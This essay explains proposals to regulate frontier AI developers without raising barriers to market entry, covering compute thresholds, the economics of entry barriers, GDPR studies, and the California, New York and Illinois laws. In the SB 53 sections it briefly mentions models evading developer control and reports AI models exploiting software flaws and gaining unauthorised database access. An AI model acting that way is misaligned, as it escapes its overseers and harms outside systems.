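# Regulating frontier AI development without restricting market entry

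## Training a frontier model and launching an AI product

Proposals for frontier AI regulation would place legal duties on the few companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models and leave most of the AI industry alone. Supporters hold that a government can strictly regulate a handful of enormous training projects without making it harder for a new company to launch, for example, a speech-to-text service. Critics reply that such rules raise the cost of entry anyway. They argue that legislators set the threshold too low, that more companies will cross it as computing gets cheaper, or that the duties end up protecting the companies already above it.

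The term "developing AI" can mean anything from a billion-dollar training project to a small firm's phone app, which makes the dispute hard to follow. It covers at least four activities, and their costs differ enormously.

### Four kinds of AI development

Training a large general model is the most expensive of these activities. A model consists largely of a huge set of numbers, called parameters. In training, computers run data through the model and keep adjusting its parameters so that its predictions improve. A model trained on broad data that can serve many different tasks is a foundation model, and a frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models of its time. Few organisations can afford to make one. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number at five to ten firms in the United States and the cost of a frontier system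 at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI as the leading developers. The most expensive training run to date cost roughly ten times as much as that of GPT-4, OpenAI's model of early 2023, according to estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*.

A developer decides separately whether and how to release a trained model. It can offer the model through its own chatbot, sell access through a programming interface that other companies' software calls over the internet, publish the parameters so that anyone can download and run them (making the model open-weight), or keep the model in-house. A single use takes very little computing compared with training. But the total across hundreds of millions of users can exceed the computing used for training by several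 orders of magnitude, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article.

Far more companies build products on a model that someone else trained than train a frontier model themselves. These downstream companies pay for access to a model or download an open-weight one, then add their own instructions, data and interface. Some also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own material. Heim and Koessler (2024) found in *Training Compute Thresholds* that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent of the computation used in the original training run and, excluding one small robotics model, at most 14 percent.

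Narrow models do one task or a few closely related ones, such as transcribing speech, classifying images or processing insurance claims. A company with suitable data can train one from scratch on rented hardware. Our speech-to-text start-up could do that or build on another firm's model, and either way it would not train a model near the frontier.

### Measuring a training run

Most proposals for laws that single out the largest training projects identify them by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that AI chips handle. Training compute counts all the operations performed during training, not how many the chips perform per second.

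Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. The same chip would take about 10,000 years to reach 10^26 operations, a figure that recurs in American bills and statutes. If the speech-to-text start-up rented 64 of these chips for four weeks to train its own model, it would perform at most 5 × 10^22 operations, about one two-thousandth of 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, used roughly 5 × 10^26 operations.

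For language models a rule of thumb gives the total from two facts about the run:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on scaling, puts the compute for this pass at twice that of the forward pass, or four operations. In sparse models, where only some of the parameters handle any given token, N counts only those.

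For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Meta's Llama 3 70B has roughly these dimensions, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at just under 10^25 operations. A model four times as large, trained on four times as much text, would need sixteen times the compute, or almost exactly 10^26 operations.

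A developer chooses N and D when it plans the run, so it can do this calculation beforehand. It is less clear what the total should include. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, known as pre-training, because scaling research is based on that figure and because many companies may later fine-tune the same model. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that the stages after pre-training already took 10 to 20 percent of a frontier model's training compute, and many observers expected the share to rise.

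### Why larger runs have produced more capable models

A model with more parameters can represent more of the patterns in its data, and more data give it more patterns to learn. Researchers have found that the average error of a model's predictions falls smoothly as compute, parameters and data grow together, a relationship called a scaling law. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found that developers should increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion as their budget grows. Performance on real tasks has generally improved as error fell, though less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely add or multiply, and the ability appeared rather suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 training operations. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured the effect of compute across 809 language models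 released between October 2022 and March 2025, using a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times the compute multiplied a model's odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance.

That last figure does not apply to models in general. Across the whole sample, compute explained only 32 percent of the variation, and the rest came from the release date, the developer's methods and the peculiarities of each model. The largest training run also does not always produce the best model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 did not rate as markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

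### Where the proposal came from

The idea of regulating only the most capable AI reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman was asked for specific reforms and proposed a government body that would license AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw those licences. He also proposed safety tests and independent audits. He thought the easiest approach would be to set the threshold at an amount of compute, and said this threshold "could go up or down as we discover more efficient algorithms". He preferred to define it by what a model can do, such as helping to create novel biological agents, but conceded that this was harder.

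Much of the later argument about market entry already appeared in that hearing. Altman wanted the regulatory pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and warned against burdens that a large company could handle and a smaller one could not. He added that smaller developers would still have to comply with some rules. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also favoured licensing, warned of rules so heavy that "only the big players can do it". Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted the law to govern particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. That choice matters to small companies because a rule about uses can apply to a start-up of any size that brings an AI product to market, whereas a rule about frontier training applies only to the model's developer.

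Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) turned the idea into a detailed proposal. Its 24 authors came from universities, research institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim. They defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They argued that developers might discover such capabilities only after training, and might then be unable to prevent misuse or stop the model from spreading. Thieves could also copy a model before its release, and a developer could use one internally without ever releasing it, so duties that began only at release might come too late. The paper recommended safety standards, reporting to regulators and some means of enforcement. It reserved licences for the highest-risk activities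 and warned that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive.

The paper limited its proposed rules in two ways that bear directly on market entry. First, it left out narrow models, even dangerous ones. Other researchers had already used a narrow drug-discovery system to propose more than 40,000 candidate toxic molecules, but Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws would handle such cases better. Second, an appendix suggested exempting any model trained with fewer than, say, 10^26 operations. That much computing would then have cost about $100 million or more. The exemption was meant to keep "small and academic developers" from having to wonder whether the rules applied to them.

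The authors expected better algorithms to produce more capability from the same compute, so a fixed compute threshold would let through increasingly capable models. They also worried that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies, and that industry experts might bend the rules in their own favour. Their scheme assumed that advanced models would keep requiring large resources, and they wrote that the best approach might change significantly if millions of people could make one.

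Altman's emphasis has since changed. Fortune (2025) described his Senate testimony of May 2025, in which he praised American entrepreneurship, as "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier.

### The argument and the claim against it

The case for regulating the frontier while leaving entry open rests on four premises.

1. The risks in question appear first in the models trained at the largest scale. Scaling makes this plausible, since the biggest runs have tended to produce the most capable models, and a new capability may surprise even the developer.
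2. A test applied at training can pick those models out. A developer can estimate compute in advance, and Heim and Koessler add that outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it. They recommend it only as a first filter, with closer evaluation to follow.
3. Companies below the line carry no duty, so their cost of entry does not rise. Compute costs money, and a high enough line therefore catches only developers with a great deal of it.
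4. The line keeps its place as technology changes. It has a good deal to keep up with: compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could repeat the feat of 2023 that many times a month.

Therefore, the argument concludes, a government can regulate frontier development while entry stays open.

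Misjudging where the risks appear, or how well compute indicates them, would leave dangerous models outside the rules. New companies would bear the burden of a mistake about costs below the compute threshold. An outdated threshold could cause either problem. Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower it over time, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, but also to raise it, because cheaper computing brings less wealthy developers within its reach.

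Opponents argue that a rule aimed at the frontier becomes a barrier to entry, making it harder for new companies to compete, whatever its drafters intend. A threshold that looks high when a law passes may be ordinary a few years later, when a start-up's model crosses it. Large developers can spread the cost of lawyers, audits and safety staff over billions in revenue, which newcomers don't have. On this view, the companies that ask for such rules may also gain from them. Not every opponent rejects the principle of regulating frontier developers. David Sacks, a venture investor and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in an October 2026 post that some ideas in a draft federal bill could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). But he predicted that the bill as written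 would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

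## What makes a rule a barrier to entry

Opponents of frontier regulation say that it creates a barrier to entry, but economists define that term in several incompatible ways. Textbooks use it broadly. One, quoted in *What Is a Barrier to Entry?* (Albrecht, 2023), describes a barrier as "something that raises the cost to new firms of entering the industry". By that standard, any legal duty that costs a newcomer money is a barrier, even if it keeps nobody out. Economists have also proposed narrower definitions, and the same AI rule can be a barrier under one but not another.

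### Rival definitions

In 1956 Joe Bain defined a barrier to entry as an advantage that established sellers have over potential entrants, measured by how far they can persistently keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms. In 1968 George Stigler instead defined it as a cost that firms entering an industry must bear and firms already there do not. *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis* (McAfee and Mialon, 2004) traces decades of confusion to this disagreement. Bain counted large capital requirements as a barrier because he found them in industries with high profits. Stigler did not, so long as entrants could use the same technology as established firms. In 1984 an American court held that the need for a large capital outlay was an important barrier in a case against AT&T, but two years later another used Stigler's definition to find no barriers in the insurance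 industry.

The choice of definition matters most for sunk costs, which a company cannot recover if it fails. A developer sinks most of what it spends on a training run, and all of what it spends on having the model audited. Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, uses a very simple market to show why the two definitions part ways here. Buyers demand a quantity Q = 1 − P at price P, and production itself costs nothing. One incumbent is already selling, and each newcomer must first sink an amount F. If N newcomers join and every firm chooses its output taking the others' output as given, the price settles at 1/(N + 2) and each firm earns 1/(N + 2)². The newcomers can therefore cover their costs only if

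F < 1/(N + 2)²

Suppose F is 0.05. Two newcomers enter and earn 0.0625 each. A third would push earnings down to 0.04, which is less than F, so it stays out, and the price is 0.25. Now a law adds a one-off compliance cost of 0.02, which raises F to 0.07. Only one newcomer can cover that, and the price rises to 0.33. The outcome is the same even if the incumbent once paid the same 0.02, because it can't recover that money. Bain would call the compliance cost a barrier, but Stigler would not if the incumbent had paid it too. Schmalensee concludes that antitrust authorities should look at what the entrant must pay, and the same reasoning applies to judging whether an AI law will keep companies out.

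Having fewer entrants is not always bad for society. Each newcomer in Schmalensee's market repeats the same sunk spending, and the waste can exceed what buyers gain from lower prices. For this kind of reason, the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker counted an unequal cost as a barrier only if it also led to a worse use of society's resources. Under his definition, an AI safety test that prevented more harm than it cost might not count as a barrier, even if it kept some companies out.

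McAfee, Mialon and Williams (2004), in *What is a barrier to entry?*, tried to settle the debate over definitions by giving the competing ideas separate names. An economic barrier is a cost that newcomers must bear and incumbents never had to, as in Stigler's definition. An antitrust barrier is a cost that delays entry and leaves society worse off than if the same firms had entered at once. They also distinguish primary barriers, which deter entry on their own, from ancillary ones, which only reinforce others. They class sunk costs and uncertainty as ancillary, but together the two can amount to a primary barrier. For example, a company about to sink $100 million into a training run has good reason to wait if a legislature is still debating the rules for it.

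The table applies the three definitions to some invented cases.

| Cost of entry | Bain | Stigler | McAfee, Mialon and Williams |
|---|---|---|---|
| A competitive training run costs $100 million for everyone | Barrier if it lets incumbents keep prices high | No barrier | Antitrust barrier if it delays entry |
| Every developer, old or new, pays $1 million to have each model audited | Barrier if it lets incumbents keep prices high | No barrier | Antitrust barrier if it delays entry |
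| Only developers that enter after the law passes pay for the audit | Barrier if it lets incumbents keep prices high | Barrier | Economic barrier, and usually an antitrust one |

The definitions treat the training run and the universal audit alike, although the first cost comes from technology and the second from legislation. That difference matters for regulation. The price of a large training run is a natural barrier that would keep most companies away from the frontier even without any AI law. A legal barrier adds to the costs a company already faces, and its relative burden depends on how large those costs are. A $1 million audit adds 1 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run. The speech-to-text start-up, which rents 64 chips for four weeks, would pay about $86,000 for its training run at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, so the same audit would cost it more than eleven times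 as much as the training.

### Four kinds of rule

A barrier to entry always applies to a particular market, and AI has many. A law can make one of them harder to enter without affecting the others. Whether it does depends largely on which of four forms the law takes.

A licensing rule requires a company to get a regulator's permission before it can sell anything. Even a free licence can be expensive, because the company keeps paying salaries while it waits. A start-up that spends $2 million a year and has no sales yet would spend $1 million during a six-month review. Incumbents that already hold a licence do not have to wait again, so the rule is a barrier even by Stigler's strict test. The rule restricts entry to whatever market the licence covers. If every AI product needed a licence, the speech-to-text company could not start selling without one.

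Some rules impose a duty on every seller. A company can start selling at once but must meet the same requirements as everyone else, such as an audit or a compliance officer, which raises the cost of entry in every market the rule covers. In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Brian Chau criticizes one such proposal from the Biden presidency, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, was considering audits at "all stages of the value chain." Chau objected that these would impose fixed costs on companies whose products could not cause the harms in question, and that the costs would burden small companies most.

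**A duty above a threshold** applies only when a model's training compute, or some measure of the company's size, exceeds a stated figure. Companies below that figure can enter their markets as before. The duty raises costs for new companies that want to start at the frontier and for existing ones growing towards it.

A law could forbid incumbents and newcomers alike from carrying out training runs above a certain size, while leaving the market below that cap open. Newcomers might find it easier to catch up, since the leaders could no longer pull ahead. But if companies could keep selling models that already exceeded the cap, they would have an advantage that no newcomer could obtain.

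Lawmakers can combine these forms. The licence that Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023 was a permission rule with a threshold, so it would have restricted entry only at the frontier. The claim that strict regulation can leave entry open therefore depends more on the threshold than on how mild the duties are, and it applies to the markets below that threshold. A company that hopes to become the next OpenAI would have to comply with the full rule and also pay for the training run.

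### How a fixed cost falls on small and large companies

If a duty costs every company $1 million a year, whatever its size, it takes up half of a $2 million annual budget but only 0.1 percent of a $1 billion one. The larger company could cover the cost with a price increase that its customers would hardly notice, while the smaller one might have to dismiss half its staff.

A threshold removes this burden from the small company. If the duty begins at $100 million in annual sales, the company with the $2 million budget pays nothing. But a growing company takes on the full cost as soon as it reaches the threshold. A company that keeps 10 percent of its sales as profit earns just under $10 million when its sales are just below $100 million. At $100 million it owes the $1 million, and its profit drops to $9 million. It has to reach $110 million in sales to earn $10 million again, so its owners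 would do better to stop just below the threshold than to grow to any point in between.

Lawmakers can soften the jump, for instance by phasing the duty in, and make it matter less by setting the line where few companies will ever be. Making the duty less costly also helps. If it cost $100,000, the company in the example would regain its old profit once its sales reached $101 million.

### What happened after the GDPR

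The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, is the best-studied recent case of a duty on nearly every seller. It passed in April 2016 and took effect in May 2018. It applies to all firms that process the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the firms are based. These firms must protect the data, answer requests to correct or delete it and, in many cases, appoint a data protection officer.

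The most dramatic estimate of the GDPR's effect on entry comes from mobile apps. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of entry of new apps fell by 47.2 percent. Developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a higher cost of entry can discourage apps that would have succeeded as well as weak ones. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total. Using a model of supply and demand, the researchers calculated that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit consumers got from apps by 32 percent.

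There is good reason to doubt that the GDPR caused all of this. Because the law reaches developers everywhere, the researchers had no unaffected apps to use as a comparison. Google was also removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at around the same time, and changing how it reviewed and recommended new ones. Apple's App Store, where developers faced the same law, held steady between the first and second quarters of 2018 and then shrank only slightly, from 2.03 million apps to 1.96 million. Janßen and colleagues have better evidence of cause in a survey of 650 German app developers, which does not depend on Google's changes to its store. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app that was already developed. The answers are self-reported, and the survey missed developers who had left the business.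 Still, they show that the law kept some finished products off the market.

In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare firms that operated only within the EU with a comparison group of similar American firms. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26 percent less data and used 15 percent less computing than the American firms. They inferred that the GDPR had raised the cost of using data by about 22 percent, with smaller increases for larger firms. But data made up so little of most firms' spending that total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, depending on the industry.

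That low figure covers only costs that vary with how much a firm produces. It leaves out fixed costs, such as the lawyer a company must hire before its first sale, which matter most for entry. Surveys that Demirer and colleagues cite put the total cost of compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. Large firms paid about 40 times as much, so compliance was far from a purely fixed cost like the one in the example above. But a large firm can easily have several hundred times the revenue of a small one, in which case the small firm still spends a larger share of its revenue on compliance.

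Evidence on profits also suggests that small firms suffered more, but this evidence is weaker than people often assume. Frey and Presidente (2024) compared firms with more and less exposure to European markets and found that technology firms lost 2.1 percent of their profits while their sales held up. An earlier draft, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), reported much larger effects. In that draft, profits fell by 8 percent across all firms and by almost twice that at small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. Since the main estimate changed so much between versions, the draft's gap between small and large firms is weak evidence on its own.

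The GDPR also affected small companies through their customers and investors. *Privacy and Market Concentration* examined more than 27,000 leading websites and found that, in the week after enforcement began, they used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 percent. A review of this research by Janßen and colleagues describes the drop in supplier use as temporary. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* found that venture deals in Europe became fewer and smaller relative to those in the United States and elsewhere after the law took effect, especially for newer and data-related companies. Jia, Jin and colleagues, in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*,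 found that American investors in particular made fewer European deals and favoured companies closer to home, so a start-up can lose funding because of a law it could afford to obey.

These studies make it likely that a general duty on all AI products would keep some small companies out, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Even for a general duty, the GDPR is an imperfect comparison. It reduced revenue as well as raising costs, because developers needed users' consent to exploit their data. In the German survey, 38 percent of the developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue afterwards. A duty to test a model or publish a safety plan would not take away a source of income in this way. The GDPR is also vague. It requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures" and leaves each firm to work out what those are. A compute threshold is clearer for a small company,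 since a start-up that trains with a two-thousandth of the stated amount can tell without a lawyer that the rule does not apply.

For the same reason, the GDPR studies provide little evidence about a rule whose threshold is far above the size of an ordinary company. They become relevant if that threshold falls, in effect, to the level of ordinary companies, as critics of frontier regulation predict.

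### French firms with 49 employees

France has long had rules that take effect when a firm reaches a certain size. A firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of its payroll, form a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and send the government monthly reports on its employment contracts. Large-scale dismissals also become more expensive. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012) examined tax records for all French firms between 1995 and 2007 and based their main estimates on about 200,000 manufacturers. Many firms reported 49 employees and far fewer reported 50.

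Garicano and colleagues estimated the cost of the duties from the shape of this distribution. In most countries the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. A fixed cost at 50 employees would produce a cluster of firms just below the line and a gap just above it, after which the usual pattern would resume. A cost for each worker would also make all the larger firms somewhat smaller, shifting the whole upper part of the distribution downwards. The French data showed all three features. They estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour for firms above the line, with little sign of a large fixed cost. Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, found the same cluster at 49 and modelled the regulation as a one-off cost on first reaching 50 employees, followed by a payroll tax.

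The estimated loss to the economy was 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if French wages could have fallen freely. In the model, firms above the threshold hire fewer people, which pushes wages down. Small firms below the threshold benefit from cheaper labour without having to pay for the duties, and their profits rise by about 7 percent when wages are flexible. Some people who would otherwise have been employees start their own firms. The threshold therefore increases entry by small firms, and the damage comes from productive companies that stay too small. If AI regulation worked the same way, critics would have more reason to worry that it discourages companies from growing than that it keeps new ones out.

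Other researchers dispute how many French firms really stayed small. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, noted that employers supply the headcount in the tax records. When they recalculated it from payroll records, which are much harder to manipulate, the cluster at 49 disappeared. The share of firms under-reporting their headcount rose from about 50 to 70 percent around the threshold. A false figure was useful because unions and staff often had no other way to find out a firm's size. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25 to 60 percent once declared headcount passed 49. On this evidence, many firms grew past 49 employees but did not report it.

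Garicano and colleagues had also tried payroll data and reported similar costs. They explained that their estimate depends mainly on the downward shift among larger firms and much less on the cluster at 49 workers. This defends the tax estimate, but not the claim that thousands of firms refuse to hire a fiftieth worker. Askenazy and colleagues also point out that any estimate of the duties' cost will be wrong if many firms above the threshold were ignoring them.

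An AI developer near a compute threshold could stay below it more easily than a French employer could stay below its own threshold. Suppose the developer plans a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations and the duties begin at 10^26. Cutting the run to just under the threshold would lower a test score of 50 percent to about 49.6 percent, according to the relationship Mertens and colleagues measured between compute and scores. The company would lose almost no performance and save the whole cost of compliance. A cluster of models just below the threshold would therefore suggest that some developers were avoiding the duties, but it would not show that the rule had done much harm to competition. A developer planning a much larger model would have to give up more performance to stay below the threshold.

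False reporting should be harder than it was in France, at least for developers that rent their computing, because the cloud provider has its own record of what they used. Developers have more discretion over whether to count operations after pre-training, because that question is unsettled.

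## How laws and bills define who is covered

A developer's discretion in counting its compute depends on the wording of the law. Every law on frontier AI has a coverage test, which determines who must comply. The test usually combines a compute threshold with a requirement that the model be general. Some laws add a size tier, which reserves the heavier duties for companies above a stated revenue or spending figure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) has all three elements, and New York and Illinois have since copied its definitions almost word for word.

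### The parts of California's test

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train frontier models. A frontier model must first be a foundation model. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a foundation model to be trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, however much compute its developer used.

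The training must also have taken more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Including integer operations stops developers from escaping the rule by training with whole-number arithmetic. The total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification, whereas Heim and Koessler had recommended counting pre-training alone. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 1.5 × 10^25 for the later stages, the model stays below the threshold by Heim and Koessler's count, but by California's it reaches 1.05 × 10^26 and the developer must comply. The definition does not mention computing used for abandoned runs or for generating artificial training data, which leaves some discretion over whether to count it.

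A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run in which it intends to pass 10^26 operations, so it is covered before the model is finished. The definition refers to the computing that the company itself has used or intends to use. A start-up that downloads another firm's frontier model and fine-tunes it with 1 percent of the original compute therefore appears to fall outside the law.

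A frontier developer counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. A technology group therefore cannot avoid the heavier duties on large frontier developers by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary, and a small developer moves into the upper tier if a large company buys it.

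### Two earlier attempts

The 10^26 threshold, which Anderljung and colleagues had suggested in July 2023, entered American law that October, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order required developers of models above the threshold to tell the federal government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. It had no revenue test. It also set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, so it could cover some narrow models that the later state laws leave out. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

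California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts, and SB 53 follows the recommendations in their report. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), calls the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills and foreign rules by a Washington think tank, finds that the most demanding bills failed in other states too, and that the ones that became law mostly require what the leading companies were already doing.

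### What California requires at each level

A company whose models are all trained with less than 10^26 operations has no duties under SB 53. A frontier developer also does not have to report incidents involving its foundation models below that threshold, though the state encourages it to.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an old one. The report gives the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, along with a way to contact the company. The statute accepts a model card, a document in which developers often publish these facts already. A frontier developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in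 imminent danger. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger.

Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

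A large frontier developer has all these duties and several more. It must write and publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it handles risks from using a model internally. It must follow that framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Its model reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months, and give its safety staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns.

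Under SB 53, only large frontier developers face civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. A developer with $200 million in revenue must still meet the law's basic duties, but the state cannot use the penalty clause to fine it for neglecting them. Its main legal exposure under the law is to employees, who can sue over retaliation.

These provisions support the claim that a frontier law can leave entry open, at least when it is enacted. The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and its definitions exempt them. But it also wrote that models from smaller companies might become dangerous in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". An opponent who expects the rules to extend to smaller companies can cite that sentence as evidence that the legislature expects this too.

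### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The legislature chose to require disclosure partly to collect evidence for later laws. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, John Bailey supports that choice. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

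Starting in January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies involved. By the same date, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

Who should be covered is still under discussion. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists this among the choices California faces at the start of implementation, along with how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also reports that some previously hypothetical dangers have been documented during the law's first year. For example, AI models have found and exploited unknown software flaws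 and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

California does not require developers to register, so outsiders have to work out who is covered. *Big tech, meet big oversight*, a summary of the Illinois act by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as likely to be affected. California uses the same definitions. Epoch AI estimates that the developer of Grok 4 also exceeds the compute threshold.

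### New York and Illinois

The legislature's original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act used a different coverage test, combining the 10^26 figure with a requirement that the computing had cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement with the legislature to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amended act as aligned with California's law. Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

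The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines foundation model, frontier model and large frontier developer as SB 53 does. It also imposes most of the same duties, but is stricter in some respects. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and as in SB 53, it applies only to large frontier developers. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and may add reporting requirements by regulation. The act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York for their academic research.

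New York also requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the office's costs before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's addresses, main owners and contacts, and the company must renew it every two years. Unlike a licensing system, the act does not require the office to evaluate the model or approve the filing, so a company can operate without waiting for a decision. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, which should make it somewhat clearer who is covered.

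Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act goes further than the California and New York laws, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the main difference as an annual audit by an independent third party. The act again uses the 10^26 figure and the $500 million tier, and only developers in the upper tier need an audit. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor examines the developer's internal controls and checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's transparency section, which includes following its own framework. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary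 and a redacted copy.

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large frontier developers must start filing an annual disclosure statement like the one New York requires. The framework and the audit become compulsory a year later. A company that first exceeds the revenue threshold after that date has 90 days to arrange its first audit.

An audit of this kind would cost little relative to the revenue of the companies that have to pay for it. At $1 million, the figure used in the earlier examples, it would cost a developer that had just passed $500 million in revenue 0.2 percent of that revenue. The price could be much higher because few people have the necessary expertise, but even a $10 million audit would cost only 2 percent.

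Lawyers disagree about how to describe the three laws together. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork of state rules, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models operate in all three states. The laws are a patchwork for covered developers, which have to track two incident deadlines, three sets of officials and an audit that only one state requires. A small company does face a single standard, since it only has to answer one question about its training compute and the answer is the same in all three states.

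### The European Union's two thresholds

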